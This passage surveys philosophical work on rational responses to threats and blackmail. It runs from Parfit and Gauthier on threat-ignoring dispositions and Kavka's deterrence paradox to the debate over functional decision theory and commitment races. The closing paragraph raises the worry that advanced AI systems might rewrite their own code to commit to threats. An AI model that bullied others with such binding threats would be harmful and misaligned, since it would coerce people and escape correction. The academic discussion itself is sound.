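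Taking the drug was sensible. Gauthier replied that the crazy acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. So Parfit supposes that the robber watched the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The beatings and the burning now achieve nothing, but they still come from a state that is protecting the family at that moment. On all three versions, these acts are rational, provided they do less harm than the drug prevents.

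This is a strong objection to a principle about dispositions in general. It has less force against a principle about ways of deliberating, since a man who burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them is hardly deliberating. However, Gauthier did not answer Parfit this way. According to Parfit, Gauthier accepted that acts resulting from the drug were rational.

### Whether a useful theory is a true one

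If a target can't become a threat-ignorer without believing that it is always rational to ignore threats, that belief could be worth having. Gauthier's original argument for his theory relied on a similar thought. He began with the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if its expected results are best for the agent. People who believe Gauthier's theory will do better, because others can trust them. The standard theory therefore implies that it is rational to believe Gauthier's theory, and from this he concluded that his theory was true.

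Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a short objection. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends. Either way, the argument doesn't support Gauthier's theory.

Gauthier later stopped using the standard theory as a premise. Parfit replies that the benefits of believing a theory still aren't evidence that it is true. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. People would gain by believing this, but it would be false.

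The 1994 paper contains a better defence. Gauthier argues that we can judge beliefs by whether they are true, which doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but that no similar independent standard exists for individual acts. He says we should instead judge acts by the ways of deliberating that support them, and judge those ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent's aim. On the standard theory, rational deliberation can defeat the aim it is supposed to serve, and Gauthier thinks we should prefer a theory that avoids this.

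Kagan's objection doesn't apply to this argument, which never assumes that the standard theory is true. But Parfit doesn't think that a theory of rationality has to make rational people better off, since crazy reasoning would still be crazy if somebody rewarded it.

### Intending to retaliate

A similar problem arises for agents who make threats to protect themselves. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

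Suppose an attack on a nation would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would add 80. The chance of an attack is 50 percent if the nation doesn't intend to retaliate and 2 percent if it does. Forming the intention lowers the expected harm from 50 to 0.02 × 180 = 3.6. After an attack, however, retaliating raises the harm from 100 to 180 and prevents nothing.

Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. He also argues that a rational and morally good person couldn't form the intention to retaliate just by deciding to, because she would know that she had conclusive reasons not to retaliate. It might then be right for her to corrupt herself deliberately, perhaps through a re-education programme that would leave her wanting revenge. Kavka was mainly discussing morality, but the same problem arises for an agent who only wants to achieve her own ends.

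In 1984 Gauthier argued that retaliating would be rational. As MacIntosh reconstructs the argument, it is rational to intend to retaliate, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliation must be rational. A critic can accept the second premise but argue that retaliation is plainly irrational, so nobody can rationally intend it. The premise they share isn't enough to settle which conclusion is right.

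Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, thinks it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate but irrational to carry it out. Gauthier called it inconsistent to accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires, but Lewis replied that his opposite judgments were about different things. Parfit adds that deterrence can work without retaliation, since the intention prevents the attack. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sides with Gauthier on the moral version of the question, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

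Lewis and Parfit seem right about a case in which the intention and the act can be judged separately. Once the attack has happened, retaliating can't undo it. Likewise, refusing the coconut can't undo the bomber's lapse. Functional decision theory, which the next section covers, challenges this separation of the disposition from the act.

Neither Kavka nor Lewis thought such cases were common. Kavka expected bluffing to be a promising alternative in most situations. Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised.

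### Gauthier's change of mind

By 1994 Gauthier no longer believed that it was generally rational to carry out a failed threat. He called this "personally somewhat embarrassing", because he had defended deterrence more than once. His new test compares following through on a commitment with never having made it.

He illustrates the test with two more neighbours, who share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing because he expects the other to maintain it alone. The other threatens to let the lane fall apart if the first stops contributing. The table compares this threat with the farmer's assurance that he will return his neighbour's help. The harvest figures come from one of Gauthier's examples, and the lane figures are invented.

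| What the person who made the commitment gets | Assurance about the harvest | Failed threat about the lane |
|---|---|---|
| If he had never made it | 5 | 6 |
| If he follows through | 8 | 0 |
| If he goes back on it | 10 | 6 |

The farmer could get 10 by leaving for Florida without helping. But returning the help still leaves him better off than if he had never given the assurance, so Gauthier counts returning it as rational. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener with 0, when he could have had 6 by never threatening. The threat may have been a good bet beforehand. If it had an 80 percent chance of success, and a shared lane is worth 10 to him, its expected utility was 8, compared with 6 for not threatening. On Gauthier's 1984 view, that made carrying out the threat rational, but he no longer held this in 1994.

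The reason is that a failed threat gives its maker new information. She issued it because she thought this was her best course of action, and she now knows that it wasn't. If she carries it out anyway, she disregards what she has learned. The farmer learns no such thing when his neighbour turns up to help, because he got what he wanted by giving the assurance.

A commitment doesn't have to be the best one available to pass the test. Gauthier imagines a buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to the buyer, he should still pay, since he does no worse than if he had made no offer. By contrast, a person may break a trivial promise to meet someone if he forgot that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview.

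The test also rules out some assurances. Suppose that returning help has an 80 percent chance of leaving the farmer with 8 and a 20 percent chance of leaving him with 0. His expected utility from giving and honouring the assurance is 6.4, which is more than the 5 he would get by saying nothing. But if he is unlucky, honouring it leaves him worse off than if he had said nothing, so he can't rationally honour it. An assurance that covers only the lucky outcome won't persuade the neighbour, who expects 8 from accepting it and 9 from staying at home.

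Gauthier's solution is to assess whole policies. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, even counting its effect on the firm's reputation, but Gauthier counts it as rational if the firm is better off following the policy than it would have been with no such policy. This allows many of the threats that the test had excluded, but not what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would harm the agent more than the whole policy could ever benefit her. Since a rational agent would not carry out such a threat, she can't sincerely make one.

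We can apply the same test to a policy of refusing. Suppose the teller is about to retire. Over his career, ten robbers would have taken 20 each from him if he had been known to pay. Because he was known to refuse, only one has come, on his last day, and this one will certainly do him 100 units of harm if he refuses. He should pay by the ordinary calculation, since he would lose 20 instead of 100. But refusing is rational by Gauthier's test, because he loses 100 in total with the policy and would have lost 200 without it. If the harm were 10,000, the test would no longer support refusing.

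Refusing the original coconut threat also fails the test, because the man loses more by dying than he has gained from his disposition. But if the disposition once saved his life, refusing passes the test, since he would already be dead without it. The policy test therefore has the same weakness as the overall-benefit version of the Inheritance Principle. The teller can reasonably ask why he should suffer 80 units of avoidable harm today because the policy saved him money in the past.

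### MacIntosh's criticism

MacIntosh (2013) argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that neither of Gauthier's theories supports following through. He calls this the reversion problem. The other man's best disposition is to ignore threats before the bomber speaks, but to hand over the coconut afterwards. If rationality requires the most useful disposition at each moment, the man should change dispositions as soon as the threat arrives. A bomber who foresees this will not be deterred. MacIntosh credits Mark Vorobej with a similar argument about retaliation.

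Gauthier suggested in correspondence that a person whose commitments would lapse in this way doesn't have the most useful way of deliberating, because others can see that the commitments are empty. MacIntosh agrees but thinks Gauthier hasn't described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. The agent's desires stay the same, and once the commitment has influenced other people, those desires favour abandoning it.

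MacIntosh also objects to the 1994 restriction on threats. In the nuclear example, a leader who can't form the intention to retaliate faces an expected harm of 50 instead of 3.6. She avoids a small chance of having to do something terrible by accepting a much larger chance of an attack. If knowingly giving up an advantage is irrational, then the farmer is also irrational when he settles for 8 instead of 10.

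His most ambitious charge is that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose the leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge. This would probably prevent an attack, so it should be rational under the theory. But it would also give her an intention that is irrational under the theory, so it should be irrational too. Parfit and Lewis can easily avoid this contradiction, since they think it can be rational to cause oneself to have an irrational intention. It arises only for someone who thinks that acquiring an irrational intention is always irrational.

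MacIntosh proposes that a rational agent should change what she wants. The leader begins by wanting to minimise all harm, but she should come to make an exception for harm that she had to threaten in order to prevent an attack. If the attack comes, retaliating will satisfy her new desires, so she can sincerely intend it beforehand. She also has no reason to change back, because that would frustrate her new desires. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational agent wouldn't need brainwashing for this, because her desires would change automatically when the change was useful, as her beliefs change in response to evidence.

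Under this proposal, the slave on the island would come to care more about defying threats than about staying alive. Refusing the coconut would then have the higher expected utility by his own preferences, just as refusing Alice might for Bob if he hated yielding to bullies. Lewis had already considered something similar in a footnote. He thought that acting on an implanted desire that doesn't fit with the rest of what a person wants is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that desire without serving the person's desires as a whole. The slave wanted to be free so that he could have a better life, and a new wish to defy the bomber doesn't make dying over a coconut any better for him.

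## Threateners who predict the response

In Parfit's story, the bomber could see that the other man had become a threat-ignorer, so he stopped threatening him. Few threateners can see a disposition directly, but some can forecast a response, perhaps from what the target has done before or from a detailed model of how she thinks. An agent who decides whether to threaten based on such a forecast is a predictor. Predictors don't threaten people they expect to refuse. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives a target any reason to refuse once a threat has arrived.

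### A blackmailer who writes only to payers

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would damage both her and her target if published. She writes a program that sends the blackmail letter, then publishes the secret if the target doesn't pay within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and she doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

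Suppose the target, Nora, would lose 20 by paying and 100 if the secret came out, the same figures as in the bank teller's case. The program makes the punishment certain if she refuses. The blackmailer correctly predicts the response of 90 percent of people who would pay and 90 percent of people who would refuse. Nora has just received the letter.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It weights each outcome by its probability given the act and what the agent has observed. Nora has the letter, so the program is running. She loses 20 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, so EDT tells her to pay.

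Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. To apply it, Nora imagines changing her act and its effects while holding everything else fixed. Her choice now can't affect whether the letter came, so she again compares a loss of 20 with a loss of 100, and pays.

EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, because leaving the $1,000 is strong evidence that the million is there. Under CDT, she should take both, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gets her $1,000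 more whether or not the million is there. In Nora's case, the letter has already revealed the prediction, so her act can't be evidence about it, and the two theories agree.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, tells an agent to choose as if fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world doing the same sum. It makes little sense to imagine one of them giving a different answer while the other's stays the same. So when Nora imagines refusing, she should also imagine the blackmailer predicting a refusal, in which case the letter would probably not have come. Her expected losses are:

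- Pay: 0.9 × 20 = 18
- Refuse: 0.1 × 100 = 10

FDT therefore recommends refusing, even though she is holding the letter and will now certainly lose 100.

Updateless choice means following the policy that has the highest expected utility by the probabilities one had before observing anything. Before the letter came, paying had an expected loss of 18 and refusing 10, so Nora should refuse. Updateless choice concerns which probabilities to use, while FDT concerns what to treat as varying with one's decision. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer combines the two by having the agent choose among policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a rule for responding instead of a single act, and she counts logical connections between decisions as well as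 physical ones.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give formulas that make the differences clear. In a simplified form, let K stand for the facts that an act A doesn't influence, and let u(K, A) be the utility of doing A when K holds:

- EDT: the value of A is the sum over K of Pr(K | A) × u(K, A)
- CDT: the value of A is the sum over K of Pr(K) × u(K, A)

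EDT uses the probability of K given the act, and CDT uses the unconditional probability of K. FDT uses the same formula as CDT but puts fewer facts in K, because it treats an accurate prediction as something the decision influences.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing partly on the grounds that Nora would have wanted to commit to it earlier. If she followed CDT or EDT and knew that a predictor was about to consider her, she would pay for a device that forced her to refuse. They think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act as if one had. Gauthier similarly argued that an act is rational if it comes from a useful disposition. Parfit's objection applies here too, because Nora's refusal can't undo the letter. A functional decision theorist would reply that the letter depended on the decision she is now making.

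### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the blackmailer is right with probability a. A payer receives a letter with probability a and loses ac on average. A refuser receives one with probability 1 − a and loses (1 − a)L. Refusing is the better policy when (1 − a)L is less than ac, which is the same as

a > L/(L + c).

For Nora this is 100/120, or about 0.83.

| Accuracy of the blackmailer | Expected loss for a payer | Expected loss for a refuser |
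|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 40 |
| 80% | 16 | 20 |
| 83.3% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 18 | 10 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 1 |

This is the earlier inequality for policies, with the blackmailer's accuracy determining how often payers and refusers receive threats. FDT recommends paying a blackmailer who is right only 80 percent of the time, so it doesn't always recommend refusing.

The worse the punishment, the more accurate the predictor has to be. In the original case, the target loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 if the secret comes out, which puts the threshold at 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares allow only for mistakes about refusers, so a payer always receives the letter and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly writes to 0.09 percent of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average, and FDT recommends refusing. At 0.11 percent, a refuser loses $1,100 on average, and FDT recommends paying. (The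 paper prints the second figure as 0.011 percent, but this must be a slip, since it would make refusing cheaper still.)

Newcomb's problem requires a much less accurate predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning algorithms on a small version of it, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is the better strategy if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time. Someone who leaves the $1 behind ends up only $1 worse off than if she had taken both boxes when the predictor is wrong about her, while a refuser ends up 80 worse off than if she had paid when the blackmailer is wrong about her.

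### The letter about termites

Another letter from a predictor looks like blackmail but works differently. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this. Philosophers call the case XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for this exclusive "or".

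If the homeowner follows EDT, she pays when she receives the letter. She reasons that if she pays, the house must be free of termites and she loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000.

If she follows CDT, she assigns some probability t to termites, which paying can't change. Her expected loss is $1,000,000t + $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000t if she refuses, so she refuses whatever t is.

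If she follows FDT, she compares what would happen for each output her decision procedure could give. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites.

| Her response to the letter | If the house has termites (1%) | If it doesn't (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

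Her decision affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites, so she refuses. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, reach the same verdict with slightly different figures. Their equations subtract $1,000 for a payer even when the house has termites and no letter comes, which makes paying look a little worse than it is.

CDT and FDT agree that she should refuse, but for different reasons. Suppose she refuses. According to CDT, if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the house would still have had termites, so the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. According to FDT, if she had paid, the letter would not have come, but the house would still have had termites.

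In Nora's case, by contrast, the blackmailer creates the danger and spares people she expects to refuse. The termite predictor doesn't threaten to do anything, and refusing to pay doesn't protect anyone's house. This is why a follower of CDT can refuse to pay the termite predictor and still give in to Nora's blackmailer. Even an evidential decision theorist would refuse to pay the predictor if she had to settle on a policy before the letter arrived, because at that point being someone who would pay is no evidence about termites.

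David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", since it can favour acts that merely bring better news. Some defenders of EDT answer similar complaints by supposing that the agent already knows her own inclinations, so she learns nothing new from her act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help with the termite letter, because the agent pays even if she already knows that she will.

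Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the termite letter supports Lewis's complaint, but they prefer an example without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. He then goes through two rounds in a cell. They tend to show him a green light if they are going to free him and a red one if they are going to torture him. The first light matches their decision 90 percent of the time. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too, and he then forgets the round. He knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

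John sees a red light. If he never pays, his chance of torture is 90 percent. If he always pays, the chance is somewhat lower, because he might be in the second round and have already seen a green light. According to EDT, he should pay, even though paying only makes the light less informative. This argument depends on a disputed assumption about how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in. But if the argument works, EDT's trouble with the termite letter doesn't come from the predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein also conclude that Lewis's charge doesn't apply to FDT, since John's decision has no influence on the coin under FDT either.

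### Ruin to save a dollar

FDT makes Nora lose 80 more than she has to. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, gives a more vivid example of such a loss in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone in future. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT refuses because blackmailers like her seldom target people who would refuse, but he argues that she has already targeted you, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

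FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If ruin is a million times as bad as losing $1, she must be wrong less than about once in a million cases. But Schwarz can stipulate that she is that accurate.

He concedes that the example won't persuade anyone who has the opposite intuition, so he also examines the claim that followers of FDT do better. Suppose Nora's blackmailer considers 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, then writes to 900 of the payers, who lose 18,000 in total, and 100 of the refusers, who lose 10,000. Refusers do better as a group, but among people who receive a letter, each payer loses 20 and each refuser loses 100.

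A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the group comparison is the right one, because FDT does worse only in situations that its followers rarely face. Schwarz agreed about the averages, but he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't prove this. The two sides disagree about whether to count the people who never received a letter.

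Some defenders try to avoid the disagreement by suggesting that Nora can't be sure she is the real Nora. If the blackmailer predicts by simulating her, she might be the simulation, and her refusal would stop the letter from being sent. That would give even a follower of CDT a reason to refuse. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so Nora would know she is real. He adds that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happened to the real Nora. The suggestion also doesn't help if the blackmailer predicts without simulating her.

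Schwarz gives another example in which followers of FDT seem to do worse even as a group. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, although his decision can't affect whether he was born. Nobody here is predicting him or deciding how to treat him.

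### MacAskill's bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. Nora violates it by refusing, because she knows she will lose 20 if she pays and 100 if she refuses.

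His own example is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A note from a long-dead predictor explains that she simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted that you would take the right one. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if your decision procedure favoured it, the box would almost certainly have been empty and you would have saved $100.

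The decision theorist Abram Demski replied that this is the best policy given the example's own probabilities. Someone disposed to take the right box almost always loses $100, while someone disposed to take the left box almost always loses nothing. Being disposed to take the left box therefore has the higher expected utility unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. Demski thinks a decision problem has to include an account of how agents get into it. He thinks we should judge a policy by how well it does over everything that could have happened, whereas MacAskill begins his evaluation with the bomb already in the box.

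MacAskill had also objected to using earlier probabilities in general. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you find you prefer hummus. You should obviously choose hummus now, but he thought a rule based on your earlier beliefs would favour avocado. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you learn. Even by the earlier probabilities, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. An updateless agent uses new information whenever a policy that uses it does better. She disregards the letter's arrival only because a policy of paying when it arrives attracts it.

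This defence correctly identifies the best policy, but it doesn't show that the best policy determines which act is rational after the bomb or the letter has appeared. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about that second claim.

### What else would change if she decided differently

FDT also has a foundational problem, because it requires Nora to suppose that her decision procedure gives a different output from the one it actually gives. If the procedure is a mathematical function, this is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of what would follow from such a supposition, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In their examples, they specify by hand what depends on the procedure's output. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible,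 and that Nora only needs to work out how the blackmailer's prediction would differ.

Schwarz replies that in mathematics anything follows from a false supposition. If Nora actually refuses, then supposing that her procedure recommends paying implies both that the letter comes and that it doesn't. He also asks whether supposing that FDT recommends paying blackmailers should change what we take it to recommend in other problems. If it does, an agent might refuse blackmail because of the benefits of a different choice in another problem.

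MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If people there use the sign as we do, the calculator gives the negative of each answer. If they use it to mark positive numbers, it does the same sums as ours in a different notation. Nothing inside the machine determines which of these it is doing. By the same reasoning, whether the blackmailer's model computes the same thing as Nora's brain may depend on how somebody interprets it.

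Most predictors don't need a model of this kind. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to choose one way in Newcomb's problem and the English the other. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT gives the same advice as CDT in such cases. In their example, the predictor looks only at eye colour, which doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, since people who favour taking only one box don't usually ask how the predictor works.

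Bentham's Bulldog strengthens the point with an example of two methods that always give the same predictions. In a blackmail version of his example, one blackmailer tests people for a gene associated with paying, another simulates them, and both always write to the same people. FDT recommends paying the blackmailer who uses the gene test and refusing the one who runs the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the method can't matter if the results never differ. A functional decision theorist can answer that the results would have differed if Nora had reasoned differently, because that would have changed the simulation but not her genes. But this answer relies on the kind of supposition that functional decision theorists have yet to explain.

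An easy repair would have Nora ask what she would expect to happen if she learned that her procedure recommended refusing. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Learning that she is disposed to refuse would be evidence that she lacks the gene, and she would count that evidence as a reason to refuse. FDT was supposed to ignore such correlations.

MacAskill also objects that a tiny change in a predictor can switch FDT's recommendation. In a series of predictors that starts with a crude physical process and gradually becomes more like a person who models the target, the switch must happen somewhere. This objection seems less serious than his others, because expected utility theory often switches its recommendation at a threshold, as it does for Nora at an accuracy of 0.83. If dependence comes in degrees, the expected losses from paying and refusing can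 change smoothly, and her choice makes little difference near the threshold. However, it is hard to say what the degrees measure.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds a causal arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might go by age, sex and education, which the agent's decision theory doesn't affect, but she might also use eye movements, body language or brain activity, which it could affect. If so, changing the agent's decision theory from outside would change the prediction too. This gives a physical meaning to the claim that a prediction depends on how someone decides, without supposing anything arithmetically impossible.

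*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes predictors who sort people into categories from predictors who simulate their thoughts. FDT applies most clearly to simulation. Its advice about categories is less certain because the predictor learned from earlier participants, who also had decision procedures. Someone who imagines their own procedure giving a different output might imagine the same of theirs. So even the verdict on a predictor who relies on nationality, which MacAskill and FDT's defenders seem to agree on, may depend on how one specifies the theory.

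### Refusing without FDT

Several other views keep some of the benefits of refusing without FDT's account of dependence. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything one can evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. On this view, if predictors can tell what sort of person Nora is, she should try to be the sort who refuses, but once the letter comes the right act is to pay. This is close to Parfit's verdict on the man with the coconut.

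Schwarz, like MacIntosh, would change what the agent wants. If Nora hated giving in so much that it felt like a further loss of more than 80, she would refuse under CDT, and a good predictor would leave her alone. He thinks this is the way to design a successful agent for a world like ours, where predictors like Newcomb's are very rare. But the method is less precise than FDT, because a proud Nora would also refuse a blackmailer who wrote to everybody, and would lose 100 only to satisfy her pride.

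Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a causal theory that evaluates policies. If Nora already had her policy when the blackmailer studied her, it could have been an ordinary physical cause of the prediction. Nora evaluates each policy by its effects, including its effect on whether the letter comes, and so she refuses. This requires her to leave out of her calculation the fact that the letter has arrived, which Barnett regards as a virtue in an agent who needs to give reliable assurances. The theory needs to explain what a policy is and when it exists. If Nora had never thought about blackmail until today, it is hard to see how a policy she chooses now could have influenced the blackmailer last week.

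Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) avoids this question. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone made predictions about her. Nora would have wanted to bind herself to refuse accurate predictors, so she refuses, even if she never thought about it.

In July 2026, a participant in the online debate about FDT proposed reading it as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that Nora should commit beforehand to refusing if she can. She could therefore commit now to doing, in every future case, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When the letter comes, she refuses because she is keeping that earlier commitment. She can admit that paying would serve her better at that point, and she doesn't have to believe she can influence the past. She makes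 the same choices as a functional decision theorist, including in MacAskill's bomb case.

This reading makes refusal easier to understand, since people sometimes keep resolutions even when breaking them would be better for them. Whether anyone could do so while looking at a live bomb is a question for psychology. Accepting this reading also means giving up the claim that made FDT controversial, that refusing is the rational act at the time. Parfit could accept the reading and still advise Nora to break the commitment if she can.

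The commitment CDT would favour also differs from the one FDT requires. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent who follows CDT would want to stop using it in future problems of this kind but keep using it in those already under way. Suppose the blackmailer made her prediction on Monday and Nora first considers committing herself on Tuesday. By CDT, a commitment to refuse can protect her from later blackmailers, but it can't affect Monday's prediction, so she should leave herself free to pay if this blackmailer's letter arrives on Wednesday. By FDT, she should refuse this blackmailer too, provided that the blackmailer predicted well enough to anticipate how Nora would reason on Tuesday.

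### When the threat really depends on the response

Even for someone who accepts FDT, a blackmailer's record of success isn't enough to justify refusing. Suppose a blackmailer has found that 95 percent of people over sixty pay, and she writes to all of them and nobody else. If Nora is sixty-five, she will receive a letter whether she would pay or refuse, even though sending 95 percent of letters to payers looks like an accuracy well above her threshold. Refusing would cost her 100 instead of 20 and wouldn't have prevented the letter, so FDT normally recommends paying, as the other theories do.

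Whether Nora should refuse depends on how much less often the blackmailer writes to her if she would refuse. By the earlier inequality for policies, refusing has to cut her chance of receiving a letter to less than a fifth. The blackmailer also has to be predicting her response to the letter itself. In a comment on MacAskill's post, a defender of updateless choice noted that the bomb case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, someone who does see one can take the right-hand box without changing the prediction. Similarly, if the blackmailer judges Nora by whether she contests her parking fines, she has a reason to contest the fines but not to refuse the blackmailer's demand.

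Nora will rarely know how the blackmailer chose her. Suppose she thinks, before any letter arrives, that a blackmailer who considers her is equally likely to be a predictor with 99 percent accuracy or someone who writes to everyone. A policy of paying has an expected loss of (0.5 × 19.8) + (0.5 × 20) = 19.9, while a policy of refusing has an expected loss of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 100) = 50.5, so she should pay even by updateless standards. Refusing is better only if she thinks the probability of facing the predictor is above about 81 percent. At even odds, if she is committed to refusing and gets a letter anyway, it is 99 percent likely to be from the blackmailer who writes to everyone.

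## When both sides commit

Nora's refusal protects her because the blackmailer predicts her response before deciding whether to write. A threatener could instead commit to punishing every refusal, whatever response she predicts. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse and the threatener, foreseeing this, might leave it alone, but it is just as plausible that the threatener commits to following through and the target, foreseeing this, gives in.

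Suppose Alice can bind herself in advance to press her button unless Bob pays $1,000, and Bob can bind himself to refuse.

| | Bob hasn't committed | Bob has committed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice hasn't committed** | No payment, no punishment: Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | No payment, no punishment: Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 |
| **Alice has committed to press** | Bob pays: Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice presses: Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

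If Alice commits first and Bob hears about it, he does best to pay. If Bob commits first and Alice hears about it, she does best to leave him alone. Going first is therefore worth $1,000 to either of them. If both commit before learning what the other has done, both get their worst result in the table.

Alice should commit unless she thinks it more than 2/3 likely that Bob already has, because she gains $1,000 if he is still free to pay and loses $500 if he isn't. Bob's commitment helps him only if Alice learns of it before making hers. If she would otherwise commit, he ends with $9,000 by staying free, $10,000 by committing in time and nothing by committing too late. He should therefore commit only if the chance of being too late is below 1/10, which is again his critical risk.

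One side's commitment can also be conditional on the other's. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation, and its spies will read the letter. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack it was supposed to deter, while forbidding it would leave Britain undefended. Alice could similarly bind herself to press if Bob refuses or if he has made himself unable to pay. If she does this before Bob commits to refusing, his commitment will ruin him instead of deterring her.

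Landis and Schwartzbach focus mainly on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically and that anyone can read. They examine two schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of something he has received, and so lose his deposit. The other scheme is immune to such commitments.

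### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. When two such agents meet, each wants to commit first and may do so before thinking carefully about what to commit to. Kokotajlo is mainly worried about advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by changing their own code, whereas people can seldom be sure of keeping a lifelong vow.

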